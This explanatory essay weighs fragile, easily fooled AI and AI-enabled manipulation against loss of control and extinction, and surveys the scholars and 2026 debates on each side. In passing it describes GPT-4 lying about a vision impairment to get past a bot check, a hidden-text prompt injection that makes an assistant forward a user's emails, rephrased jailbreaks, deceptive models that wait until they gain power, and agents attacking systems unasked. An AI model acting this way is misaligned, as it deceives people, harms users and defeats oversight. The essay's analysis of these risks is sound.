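# Whether "dumb" AI and its manipulation are a greater danger than human extinction: the argument and the evidence

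## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, driving a car or writing a letter. Nearly everyone who studies it accepts that it can do harm, but they disagree about which harm deserves the most concern. One side argues that AI is dangerous because it is unintelligent, easily fooled and useful for deceiving people, and that these dangers matter more than the possibility of AI escaping human control and wiping out humanity. Opponents answer that nobody could reverse such an escape, so preventing it must come first. A third group regards the two dangers as one problem and sees little sense in ranking them.

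The disagreement is partly about facts and values and partly just about words. People in this debate use "dumb" in three senses and "manipulation" in two. AI has also changed in kind since the argument began.

### The main terms

**Narrow AI** can do only one kind of task, such as sorting spam from other mail. A **general-purpose model** can do many kinds without being rebuilt. The model behind a chatbot, for example, can draft a complaint to a landlord, translate a recipe and find a mistake in a spreadsheet. European law, as quoted in the European Commission's guidance on the AI Act, defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and competently performs "a wide range of distinct tasks". The border between the two categories is not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, counts some models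 that predict the shapes of biological molecules as general-purpose, because scientists can adapt them to several uses.

An **agent** is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, with little human direction. If a user asks about a weekend in Lisbon, a chatbot offers advice, while an agent searches for flights, compares hotels and pays with the user's card. Most agents today consist of a general-purpose model and software that gives it a memory and a web browser and lets it operate a computer. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person follows it, but an agent may have spent the user's money before anyone checks what it did.

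**Misuse** is harm that people deliberately use AI to cause, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write a letter in the style of the victim's bank. **Loss of control** means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Everyday life offers no full example, but a small one would be an office's AI purchasing agent that keeps placing orders after the manager has told it to stop, and has copied itself onto computers the manager cannot find. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that whether people can misuse a model depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks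 wrong.

Writers differ widely on what counts as loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) considers control lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. It also cites a scale with three degrees. "Deviation" does little harm and is easy to end, "bounded" loss of control does severe harm that people can still interrupt, and "strict" loss of control is both severe and hard to interrupt. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) counts only cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". An agent that deletes a file against orders could qualify under the first paper's definition but would fall far short of the second's. People who say loss of control should come first mean the stricter kind, which can happen without a rebellion. In what researchers call passive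 loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because their competitors are doing so, or because they have come to trust the machine.

**Existential risk** is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A large enough asteroid impact would be an example without AI. Loss of control and existential risk overlap but are not the same. People might permanently lose control of AI and survive, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out, though perhaps they would no longer decide anything important. Misuse could also be existential, if someone used AI to build a weapon that killed everybody.

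The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups these dangers differently from the two sides of the dispute. It classes both unreliable output and loss of control as "malfunctions", and the use of AI to manipulate people as malicious use. Under this scheme, people who fear stupid machines and people who fear uncontrollable ones are both worried about machines that fail to do what people want. The claim that dumb AI and its manipulation are the greater danger combines a malfunction with a malicious use.

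### Three meanings of "dumb"

In one sense, a system is dumb if it cannot work outside its task. A spam filter is dumb in this way, and so is a program that plays chess better than any human but cannot play draughts. This sense concerns the system's scope, which anyone can check by giving it a different task.

"Dumb" can also mean easily fooled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that chatbots which refuse a harmful request will sometimes grant it if the user rephrases it or breaks it into smaller steps. This weakness is a form of fragility, the tendency of a system to fail when its input differs from what it learned from, whether by accident or because somebody designed the input to make it fail. A related term is jaggedness, which means uneven ability. A jagged system beats experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy, so two people can observe the same model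 and form opposite opinions of it.

"Dumb" can also mean lacking understanding. The philosopher Shannon Vallor holds that general intelligence presupposes sentience, and that nothing inside a language model could support an experience such as pain, however fluently the model talks about it. The computer scientists Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun have argued that a system trained on language alone will never come near human intelligence. Both arguments appear in *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from Brookings, the Washington research institute. It concludes that more urgent harms should come first. A system without understanding could still be dangerous, though. A chess program does not need to understand chess to win, and the commentary grants that a very capable system without free will or purposes of its own could do great damage if its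 developers specified the task badly.

A general-purpose model can clearly do more than one task, but it may still be easy to fool, and philosophers disagree about whether it understands anything. The claim "AI is dumb" can therefore be false, true or undecided for the same model, depending on which of the three senses the speaker means.

### Two meanings of "manipulation"

Manipulation *of* AI means using crafted inputs or training data to make a system act against the wishes of its owner or user. Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to read some hotel reviews and book a room. One of the web pages contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reading it to forward its user's recent emails to a stranger. The woman doesn't see the instruction, but the assistant reads it and forwards her emails. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for hiding instructions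 in material that an AI system reads so that it follows them instead of its user's.

Manipulation *by* AI means using AI to change what people believe or do by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. For example, a chatbot might ask a voter what he worries about, learn that it is crime, and give him invented figures about one candidate's record until he changes his mind. If the figures were accurate and the argument fair, this would be persuasion, which canvassers have always practised and nobody needs to forbid.

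The ease with which a hidden sentence can hijack an AI assistant is not evidence that chatbots can corrupt elections, though arguments about dumb AI often treat it that way. Hijacking works because the assistant is weak, whereas a chatbot changes a voter's mind because it is good at conversation, so its influence doesn't come from being stupid. The two problems also have different victims and remedies, since making an assistant immune to hidden instructions does nothing to protect voters from a persuasive chatbot.

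The two can also occur together, as when someone plants text that causes a shopping assistant to mislead customers. AI can manipulate people even when no one intends it to. Brookings recounts a test in which researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4 to hire a person to help it get past a check designed to keep bots out. The model falsely told the worker that it was a person with impaired vision, though the researchers had not wanted it to lie. Because no one misused the model, the case is closer to worries about controlling AI than to worries about fraud.

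### How the dispute developed

In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that the development of full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, 2014). Hawking, who had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, was answering questions about new software that learned how he thought and suggested the words he might want next. He had found the primitive forms of AI that existed very useful, but he feared a machine that matched or surpassed people and then redesigned itself at an ever-increasing rate, while humans, limited by biological evolution, could not keep up. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, disagreed in the same report and expected people to stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", though he thought nobody could know whether a machine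 cleverer than us would help us, ignore us or destroy us.

In the same year, Hawking and the researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell drew a distinction that still fits the dispute. They wrote that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all.

Many computer scientists thought long-term dangers from AI were too distant to worry about. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, is reputed to have compared such worries in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2017, two essays in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, made the case at more length. In *AI Dangers*, Dubhashi and Lappin called the jump from then-current machine learning to superintelligence "more than fanciful", where superintelligence means AI far better than people at virtually every mental task. They observed that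 almost all recent advances had come where there were large amounts of training data. Alan Bundy's companion essay, *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, went further and made the claim in dispute here, that the real threat comes from machines that are too dumb.

By 2023 chatbots had brought the subject to public attention. On 30 May 2023 hundreds of scientists, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement did not mention how extinction might happen, so people who feared engineered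 plagues and people who feared runaway machines could both endorse it. The press release added that existing harms also needed attention.

The argument intensified again in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

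Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He gave the figure as a personal view, and it covers only extinction, not futures in which people survive but lose control. Asked about the estimate on British television, Hinton called it "not unreasonable", Philip Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026).

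On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slowing, but not halting, improvement in what AI models can do. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and that July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His most specific warning, well short of extinction, was that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump stood in the way of a coordinated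 slowdown.

Sceptics answered quickly. Ball described the extinction story as one that the AI industry itself had imposed on the public. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, wrote that he worried less about AI wiping out humanity than about people using AI to harm one another. This resembles Bundy's 2017 claim, except that Bundy was concerned about machines failing when people trust them too far, while Franzen fears they will work as directed for people who want to do harm.

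### Which systems each argument concerns

The claim that AI is too dumb to threaten humanity was first made about narrow systems. Bundy's examples were a chess computer, a self-driving car, a quiz-playing program and a Go-playing program, none of which could do the others' tasks. The strongest systems of December 2026 are general-purpose agents. As recently as 2023, in Amodei's judgement, models could not yet act coherently as agents.

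An argument based on narrowness does not apply to these newer systems, although it still holds for the many narrow ones in use. An argument based on fragility may apply to them with more force, because a deceived agent can act on the deception before anyone steps in. Many of the warnings about extinction concern another kind of system that does not yet exist. Coxon, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026), wrote of coming "superhuman systems that can hack anything". His forecast could be right even if present-day chatbots are gullible and unsafe to trust.

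Labels don't reliably show which kind of system an author means. The 2025 Brookings commentary calls GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "narrow systems" and argues that the harm they can do is limited in scope because they are narrow. Both are general-purpose under the definitions in the AI Act and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Brookings appears to use "narrow" for anything short of human-level intelligence in all domains. That would make every AI system of the time narrow, including those that could write software, give legal advice and tell plausible lies.

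## The case that weak, easily fooled AI is the greater danger

The case for worrying most about weak AI comes from several writers who do not agree on everything. Put together, their argument runs like this:

1. AI systems are fragile, and fail when they meet something unlike what they learned from.
2. People trust these systems too much.
3. Bad actors can exploit both the systems and the people who rely on them.
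4. These harms are happening now.
5. Extinction would need further steps that are remote and that people would see coming.
6. Attention is limited, and so are money and lawmakers' time.
7. So the present dangers should come first.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues come closest to asserting all of this in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema. Alan Bundy, who argued in a 2017 essay that the danger is machines that are too dumb, worries about fragile systems and the people who trust them, but the harms he describes are accidents. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the longest defence of the claim that catastrophe is remote. Hanna and Bender, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, want research and policy to concentrate on present harms.

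Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, only partly shares this view, since a person can think AI is dumb without thinking it is dangerous. He thinks AI is no threat to humanity, but Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he also considers many of its other risks overblown.

The conclusion is about which danger to work on first, and that may not be the worst one. A family can sensibly mend a leaking roof before insuring the house against earthquakes without believing that leaks are worse. The argument shows that weak AI is the *greater* danger only if the chance of extinction is also very small, so it depends mostly on the claim that extinction is remote. It also depends on the claim that attention is limited, because otherwise governments could deal with both.

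### Fragile machines and trusting people

The health-software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that one of the model's clues was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That clue predicts sepsis very well in old records, but on the ward it appears only after a doctor suspects the disease, when a warning is no longer much use.

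The software failed without any attack, because conditions on the ward differed from those in the test and because people took good test results as a sign that it would work.

In *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Bundy begins his explanation of such misplaced trust by describing intelligence, as the philosopher Aaron Sloman does, as a space of many dimensions. A machine can be far ahead of every human in one dimension and have no ability in the others. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not even move the pieces on the board. People who predict a "singularity", the moment when machines overtake us, tend instead to picture intelligence as a single scale, rather like IQ, with each animal species at its own height and AI climbing past them.

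People judge a machine as they would a person. Someone who beats everybody at Go is probably bright in other ways, so people assume the same of a program that does, and they rely on it for tasks it isn't competent to do. A diagnostic program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its range. Bundy wanted designers to give each system a model of its own limits so that it could warn users when a task exceeded those limits. He also wanted systems to explain their reasoning in terms users could follow.

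The idea that intelligence has many dimensions is a good argument against the claim that faster chips must eventually produce a superior being. It is less effective against the fear of dangerous machines, because a machine need not surpass people in every dimension to hurt them. Skill at planning and at breaking into computers might be enough, even if the machine could not do a simple physical task like folding a shirt.

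Bundy also expected AI to stay narrow, based on the systems of 2017. He borrowed a comparison with flight from Margaret Boden. Engineers understand how birds fly, but they build aeroplanes because an artificial bird would cost far more and people can already fly without one. He thought developers would likewise produce a "zoo" of specialised machines and never a general one. The economics have instead favoured general models. One large language model now does work that once needed many separate programs, and Narayanan and Kapoor remark that such models have made it relatively trivial to develop a translation application.

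Bundy also predicted, more accurately, that the areas where AI succeeds would widen and the areas of dumbness would shrink without disappearing. That is a fair description of the uneven abilities of current models.

### The exception for weapons

The abstract of *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* states that dumb machines threaten "individual humans, but not … humanity". But later in the essay, Bundy allows that a dumb machine could threaten humanity if people were stupid enough to let it launch weapons of mass destruction by itself.

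Bundy thought the world had come close to a disaster caused by weak AI. In 1983 Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, or Star Wars, in which satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch and lasers would destroy the missiles on their way up. The system would have had only seconds to act, so no human could have checked its decision. Bundy was among many computer scientists who argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that started the very war the system was meant to prevent. Early-warning systems had already mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but each time a person was there to call off the response. When Bundy and some Edinburgh colleagues met scientists from Britain's Ministry of Defence who were working on the plan, the scientists admitted that they agreed with this analysis. A saner plan later replaced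 it.

Bundy's other example is the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in well under an hour. He thought it showed how vulnerable society was to a financial system run by "secret, competing and super-fast autonomous agents".

Taken literally, Bundy's two statements conflict, since a machine that might start a nuclear war threatens more than individuals. They are consistent if dumb machines threaten humanity only when people give them the power to do so. But this makes the essay much less reassuring, because if the scale of the harm depends on what a machine controls, being dumb does not make it safe. Bundy's own account of misplaced trust also gives reason to expect that people will hand over that power, because they will mistake success at one task for good judgement in general. He therefore makes a better case that dumb AI could endanger humanity than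 that it could not.

The historical evidence for the exception is suggestive but thin. Nobody built the 1983 system, so the case against it remained a forecast. The false alarms were real, but people caught them. The flash crash was caused at least partly by many programs interacting at high speed, which is a different fault from one program operating in conditions it can't handle. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more hopeful lesson from the crash, which led to new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers that halt the market when prices move too far. But society could learn from the crash because it survived, and an accidental nuclear war might not leave it that chance.

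Richards and colleagues agree with Bundy about weapons and go a little further. They think that if AI ever contributes to millions of deaths through a nuclear strike system, that AI is more likely to be flawed and not very intelligent. They mention the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which needed only a list of circumstances stored on tape. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study, so their optimism does not extend to the setting in which weak AI could kill the most people.

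### Steering people without understanding them

Bundy's machines do harm by failing. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence, then at Amazon and the University of Sheffield, described machines that do harm by succeeding at something trivial. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, starts from a ratio that he calls the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ communication bandwidth

Lawrence roughly estimates that simulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ calculations per second, while a person can communicate only about 100 bits per second by talking or reading, a ratio of about 10¹⁶. A desktop computer manages about 10¹⁰ calculations per second and can transmit about 10⁹ bits per second, a ratio of 10. Computers can share nearly everything they compute, while people can share only a minute part of what they think. Lawrence believes people's freedom depends partly on this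 limit, because it keeps others from seeing all their motives.

A program that chooses adverts or news stories can influence people without understanding them. It has a simple goal, such as getting people to click. It records what each person sees and does, tries variations on millions of people, and keeps whatever works. A man who clicks on stories that flatter his politics gets more of them. Lawrence calls this "System Zero" and describes it as "fully aligned with what we want, but not what we aspire to". The name extends the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's scheme, in which System 1 is fast, unconscious thought and System 2 is slow, conscious thought. System Zero sits beneath both and works on people through their unconscious preferences.

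System Zero is "dumb" only in the sense that it understands nothing about the people it influences. That is part of the problem, because it cannot distinguish a passing impulse from a considered wish. It still predicts clicks well, and it would have less influence if its predictions got worse. Its manipulation also doesn't require a bad actor. Lawrence thinks fake news spread among like-minded groups without anyone planning it, because algorithms gave people what they superficially wanted.

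The paper argues from analogy and orders of magnitude and does not measure anyone's beliefs. Companies certainly optimise what people see, but how much this changes people is less certain. Narayanan and Kapoor count social media among the cases where market forces failed to protect the public, yet they describe research on its harms as inconclusive and contested, because it is very hard to attribute a social ill to a particular algorithm.

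Lawrence has since extended the idea to chatbots. According to a summary by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, he asks in his book *The Atomic Human* how people could prevent a machine from manipulating them if it came to understand them more deeply. This adds to his worry in 2017, which was about machines that did not understand people. In the same book he dismisses the singularity as "hooey" and observes that none of the AI systems he has worked with has expressed any ill will towards him. The absence of ill will is poor evidence of safety by his own standards, since he expected System Zero to do damage without it.

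Richards and colleagues rank people who misuse AI to manipulate others "perhaps foremost" among the real risks. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why developers cannot prevent this by making models refuse. A fraudster targeting a company's employee may ask a model for help with several innocent-looking tasks, such as reading social media profiles and writing a persuasive email. The model has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The best defences are therefore email filters, secure browsers and staff training.

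Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about AI's persuasive power. They predict that it will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that many experiments test little more than whether people will change an opinion or give a £20 bonus to charity, which is far from persuading someone to do something dangerous. If they are right, AI will contribute to fraud and propaganda more by being cheap than by being persuasive. That would weaken both the fear that an AI could talk its way out of human control and the more alarming claims about manipulation today.

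### Why extinction looks remote

Richards and colleagues do not call human extinction impossible. They grant, for the sake of argument, that somebody may build a superintelligence, and ask how it could kill everyone. They argue that intelligence has not been the deciding factor in past extinctions, contrary to the popular view that cleverer species wipe out less clever ones. In the Late Devonian period, plants spread rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which scientists believe helped cause the loss of three quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

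One species usually destroys another by competing for its resources, by hunting it or by altering its environment. Richards and colleagues consider whether AI could do the same:

- **Resources:** people supply AI with its electricity, chips and raw materials. Before it could manage alone, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, and the building of data centres, along with all the logistics between them.
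- **Hunting:** AI cannot hunt people. It could kill great numbers of them if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build such weapons and give it that control.
- **Environment:** people decide how many data centres to build and how to power them.

They call each major step towards a fully automated economy a checkpoint, a point at which people could notice the danger and intervene. They expected the steps to come slowly, because robots were improving much more slowly than software. That premise dates from 2023 but still holds. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, quotes LeCun as saying that no robot can yet do what a ten-year-old can do without training.

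According to the essay, a superintelligence would also presumably want to preserve people because it would realise that it needs them, much as people need the plants that produce oxygen. This is the weakest step in the argument. Humans need plants but still clear forests. The reasoning also requires an AI prudent enough to protect its own supply chain, although the essay's own view is that catastrophe is more likely to come from a flawed one. Even if an AI needed some people to run the power stations, it would not need to leave them in charge.

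The checkpoints are more convincing, but they only help if people recognise them and stop, even if their competitors do not. Some may also be hard to see, since governments tend to build weapons in secret. The checkpoints on resources are steps towards an AI that could survive without humanity, but an AI could kill people with an engineered disease without any automated mines, whether or not it outlasted them.

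An AI might also try to get past the checkpoints by persuading people to build its power stations or fire its weapons. Richards and colleagues answer that the obvious protection is to tackle today's scams. Anti-phishing training and software protect people against human fraudsters, and similar measures could protect them against AI, whereas guessing at a superintelligence's tactics yields no practical steps. How well this works depends on the defence. Teaching staff to look for bad spelling is useless against an AI that writes well, but requiring two employees to approve every large payment still helps because it does not rely on either of them spotting the lie.

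Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They call AI a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained under human control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is slow even when invention is fast. Electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, until owners reorganised their factories around them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

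This leads them to treat each risk separately. They propose liability and safety engineering for accidents, sector-by-sector regulation for races between companies, and, for misuse, stronger defences around the likely targets. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI pursues something its developers never intended, "speculative", meaning that the true probability may be zero and further research could establish whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements then settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement now could show that it is zero.

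Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a badly designed AI would ever get enough power to cause a catastrophe. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. A deceptive AI might behave well until it had power, and they acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard this as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle partly by examining models' internals and partly by using other AI to detect deception.

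Two claims in this case are in tension. Bundy says people trust machines too readily, while Narayanan and Kapoor say organisations will give machines power only after the machines have proved reliable. If Bundy is right, organisations will sometimes skip the gradual testing that keeps extinction remote. Both claims can hold only if institutions are much more careful than individuals, as they often are in aviation but were not with the sepsis tool.

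### Pascal's wager and limited attention

Richards and colleagues object to the argument that even a remote danger might deserve attention if it were bad enough. They compare it to Blaise Pascal's wager, which holds that it is rational to believe in God because the alternative risks eternal damnation. An infinite penalty multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so by this reasoning extinction outranks every lesser harm, however unlikely it is.

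The objection is sound against anyone who argues that way, but most of the calculation works just as well with finite numbers. Suppose extinction would kill the roughly eight billion people now alive. With a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and many ordinary dangers are worse. With a 10% chance, which Hubinger's estimate implies, it is 800 million, which is serious without any appeal to infinity. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) found that people in the field put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes much more. Pascal's wager is a fair comparison only if those estimates are far too high.

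Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates have no sound basis. An insurer can price car insurance because there have been many accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes and no model for calculating their probability. This objection is stronger than the one about Pascal. But it does not show that the probability is small, because if a risk cannot be estimated, calling it one in a million is no more justified than calling it one in ten.

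Richards and colleagues also argue that if AI researchers truly believed in the danger, they would want to halt all research, outlaw the chips it runs on or even bomb data centres. Most would refuse, so at some level they must think extinction is a distant prospect. This argument was stronger in 2023, before Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown. It also leaves out the competition that Coxon described. People may continue with something they believe is dangerous if stopping alone would achieve nothing.

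The last premise is that attention is limited. Governments can pass only so many laws each year, researchers can study only so many problems, and the public tends to focus on whatever everyone else is focusing on. Richards and colleagues claim that putting existential risk first may hinder efforts to deal with known harms, while dealing with known harms does not hinder efforts to prevent extinction. They object to making existential risk a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, though they do not want research on it to stop. They offer little evidence that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other.

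Their examples of conflicting rules are more persuasive than the general point about attention, because the remedy for one danger would make the other worse however much time and money governments had. A ban on releasing models openly might help to contain a dangerous AI, but it could also protect monopolies and make AI companies harder to scrutinise. Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their policy on this conflict. Restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would make sense against a superintelligence. If AI is a normal technology, the restrictions would concentrate power and create single points of failure, since one flaw in a widely used model would affect everyone who relied on it.

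Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means preparing society to absorb many kinds of shocks. Some of the measures they favour, such as reporting rules for AI failures and protection for whistleblowers, would help whichever side is right. They admit that others, including the open release of models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course.

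### How the argument changed by 2026

Richards and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AI was easily fooled, invented falsehoods and sometimes failed at basic reasoning about causes. By 2026 general-purpose agents had made Bundy's argument outdated, because it relied on AI being narrow. Newer sceptics either argued that AI was dumb in some other way or stopped relying on the claim that it was dumb.

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun argued that language had turned out to be easy for machines and the physical world hard. Nam reports his example of driving, which a teenager can learn in a few hours of practice, although no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that on the same day LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that present AI was not smart enough to control humanity. He thought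 that, apart from mathematics and software development, present AI mostly reproduces what people already know. He expected gradual progress in many fields rather than the sudden arrival of an all-powerful machine, and considered AI development safer than building jets, given proper standards.

Mathematics and software are a large exception. Breaking into a computer is software work, and so is much of building better AI. LeCun also says that a system which acts in the world, including the digital world, must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, since otherwise nobody can be sure that it will act safely. That is a good reason to worry about the agents now in use, and it supports the case that weak AI is dangerous better than it supports his own calm. His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that can make such predictions, and if it succeeds, the limitation he offers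 as reassurance will be gone.

LeCun also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about safeguards. He told his audience in Seoul that developers can adjust language models not to give dangerous answers. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this training useful against casual misuse but extremely brittle against a determined attacker.

The journalists who responded to the extinction warnings that autumn relied much less on the claim that AI is stupid. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, lists fraud, the generation of child sexual abuse images, breaches of artists' copyright and deepfakes that undermine democracy. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds data centres and AI used in war. Better AI would not end these harms and might well make some worse, so the journalists' argument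 could still hold however much the technology improved.

### Whether extinction talk serves the companies

Ball and Lennard also ask who gains from talk of extinction. One answer is AI companies, because such talk advertises their product as powerful enough to end civilisation. Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings are part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She thinks the warnings distract from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

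Lennard sees the extinction warnings of September 2026 as a convenient way for executives to avoid addressing the harms people already know about. She finds the timing suspicious because they came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She does not claim to know whether the executives are sincere, and thinks it makes no difference to the effect. Ball believes Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe's point that existential claims can create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it.

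In his Prospect essay, Ball describes a broader problem he calls narrative capture. The industry has spent years presenting its founders as geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand, and technical progress as a law of nature. When insiders then predict disaster, journalists assume the insiders know best and seldom ask how they arrived at their figures. Saying that an AI "goes rogue" also shifts responsibility, because the public may forget to ask what its makers did wrong.

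AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* tries to connect talk of extinction to a political result. US and European documents from 2016 and 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement published that May and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules the big AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months afterwards she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. This sequence is consistent with the link but doesn't establish that fear of extinction caused the push, and a politician who took extinction seriously would have had a reason to want stricter rules.

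There is also evidence on the other side. LeCun, who has no sympathy for the warnings, told Forlini that they were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell in the days after the September warnings, though she expects the same people to profit from investment in both AI and AI safety.

Dismissing the danger can be profitable as well. Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google when he helped write the Noema essay, and LeCun argued against a slowdown while running his own AI company. Their interests are a reason to check their arguments carefully, and the same is true of Amodei and Altman, but the chance of extinction doesn't depend on who profits from talking about it.

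## The case that loss of control should come first

The argument for putting loss of control first concerns the systems AI companies are trying to build more than the ones they sell now. Its proponents expect the companies to build systems that outperform experts at nearly every task. Nobody yet knows how to make the aims of such systems reliable, and a capable system with the wrong aims could gain power, partly by persuading people to hand it over. Nobody could then undo the result, so proponents conclude that preventing even a modest chance of it is more important than preventing harms from which society recovers.

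The best-known advocates agree on this reasoning much more than on the odds. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next few decades at 10% to 20%, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 about his interview with the Guardian. Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which gives no figure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and mean the title literally. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene soon and aggressively.

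### Judging AI by its direction

Soares and Yudkowsky answer no to the question in their title, *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* Yudkowsky has worked on the problem since 2001 and Soares since 2013, so chatbots did not prompt their worry. The leading AI companies openly say they are aiming for superintelligence, and Soares and Yudkowsky call chatbots "a pit stop along the way". They do not claim to know when the companies will get there, and say it could take a decade or a researcher could make the decisive breakthrough tomorrow.

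MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can often give an AI more computing power by connecting more chips. Within about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of Go and surpassed every human player in three days. Go is a favourable example, though, because a program can play itself millions of times and always knows who won, which isn't possible in medical research or politics.

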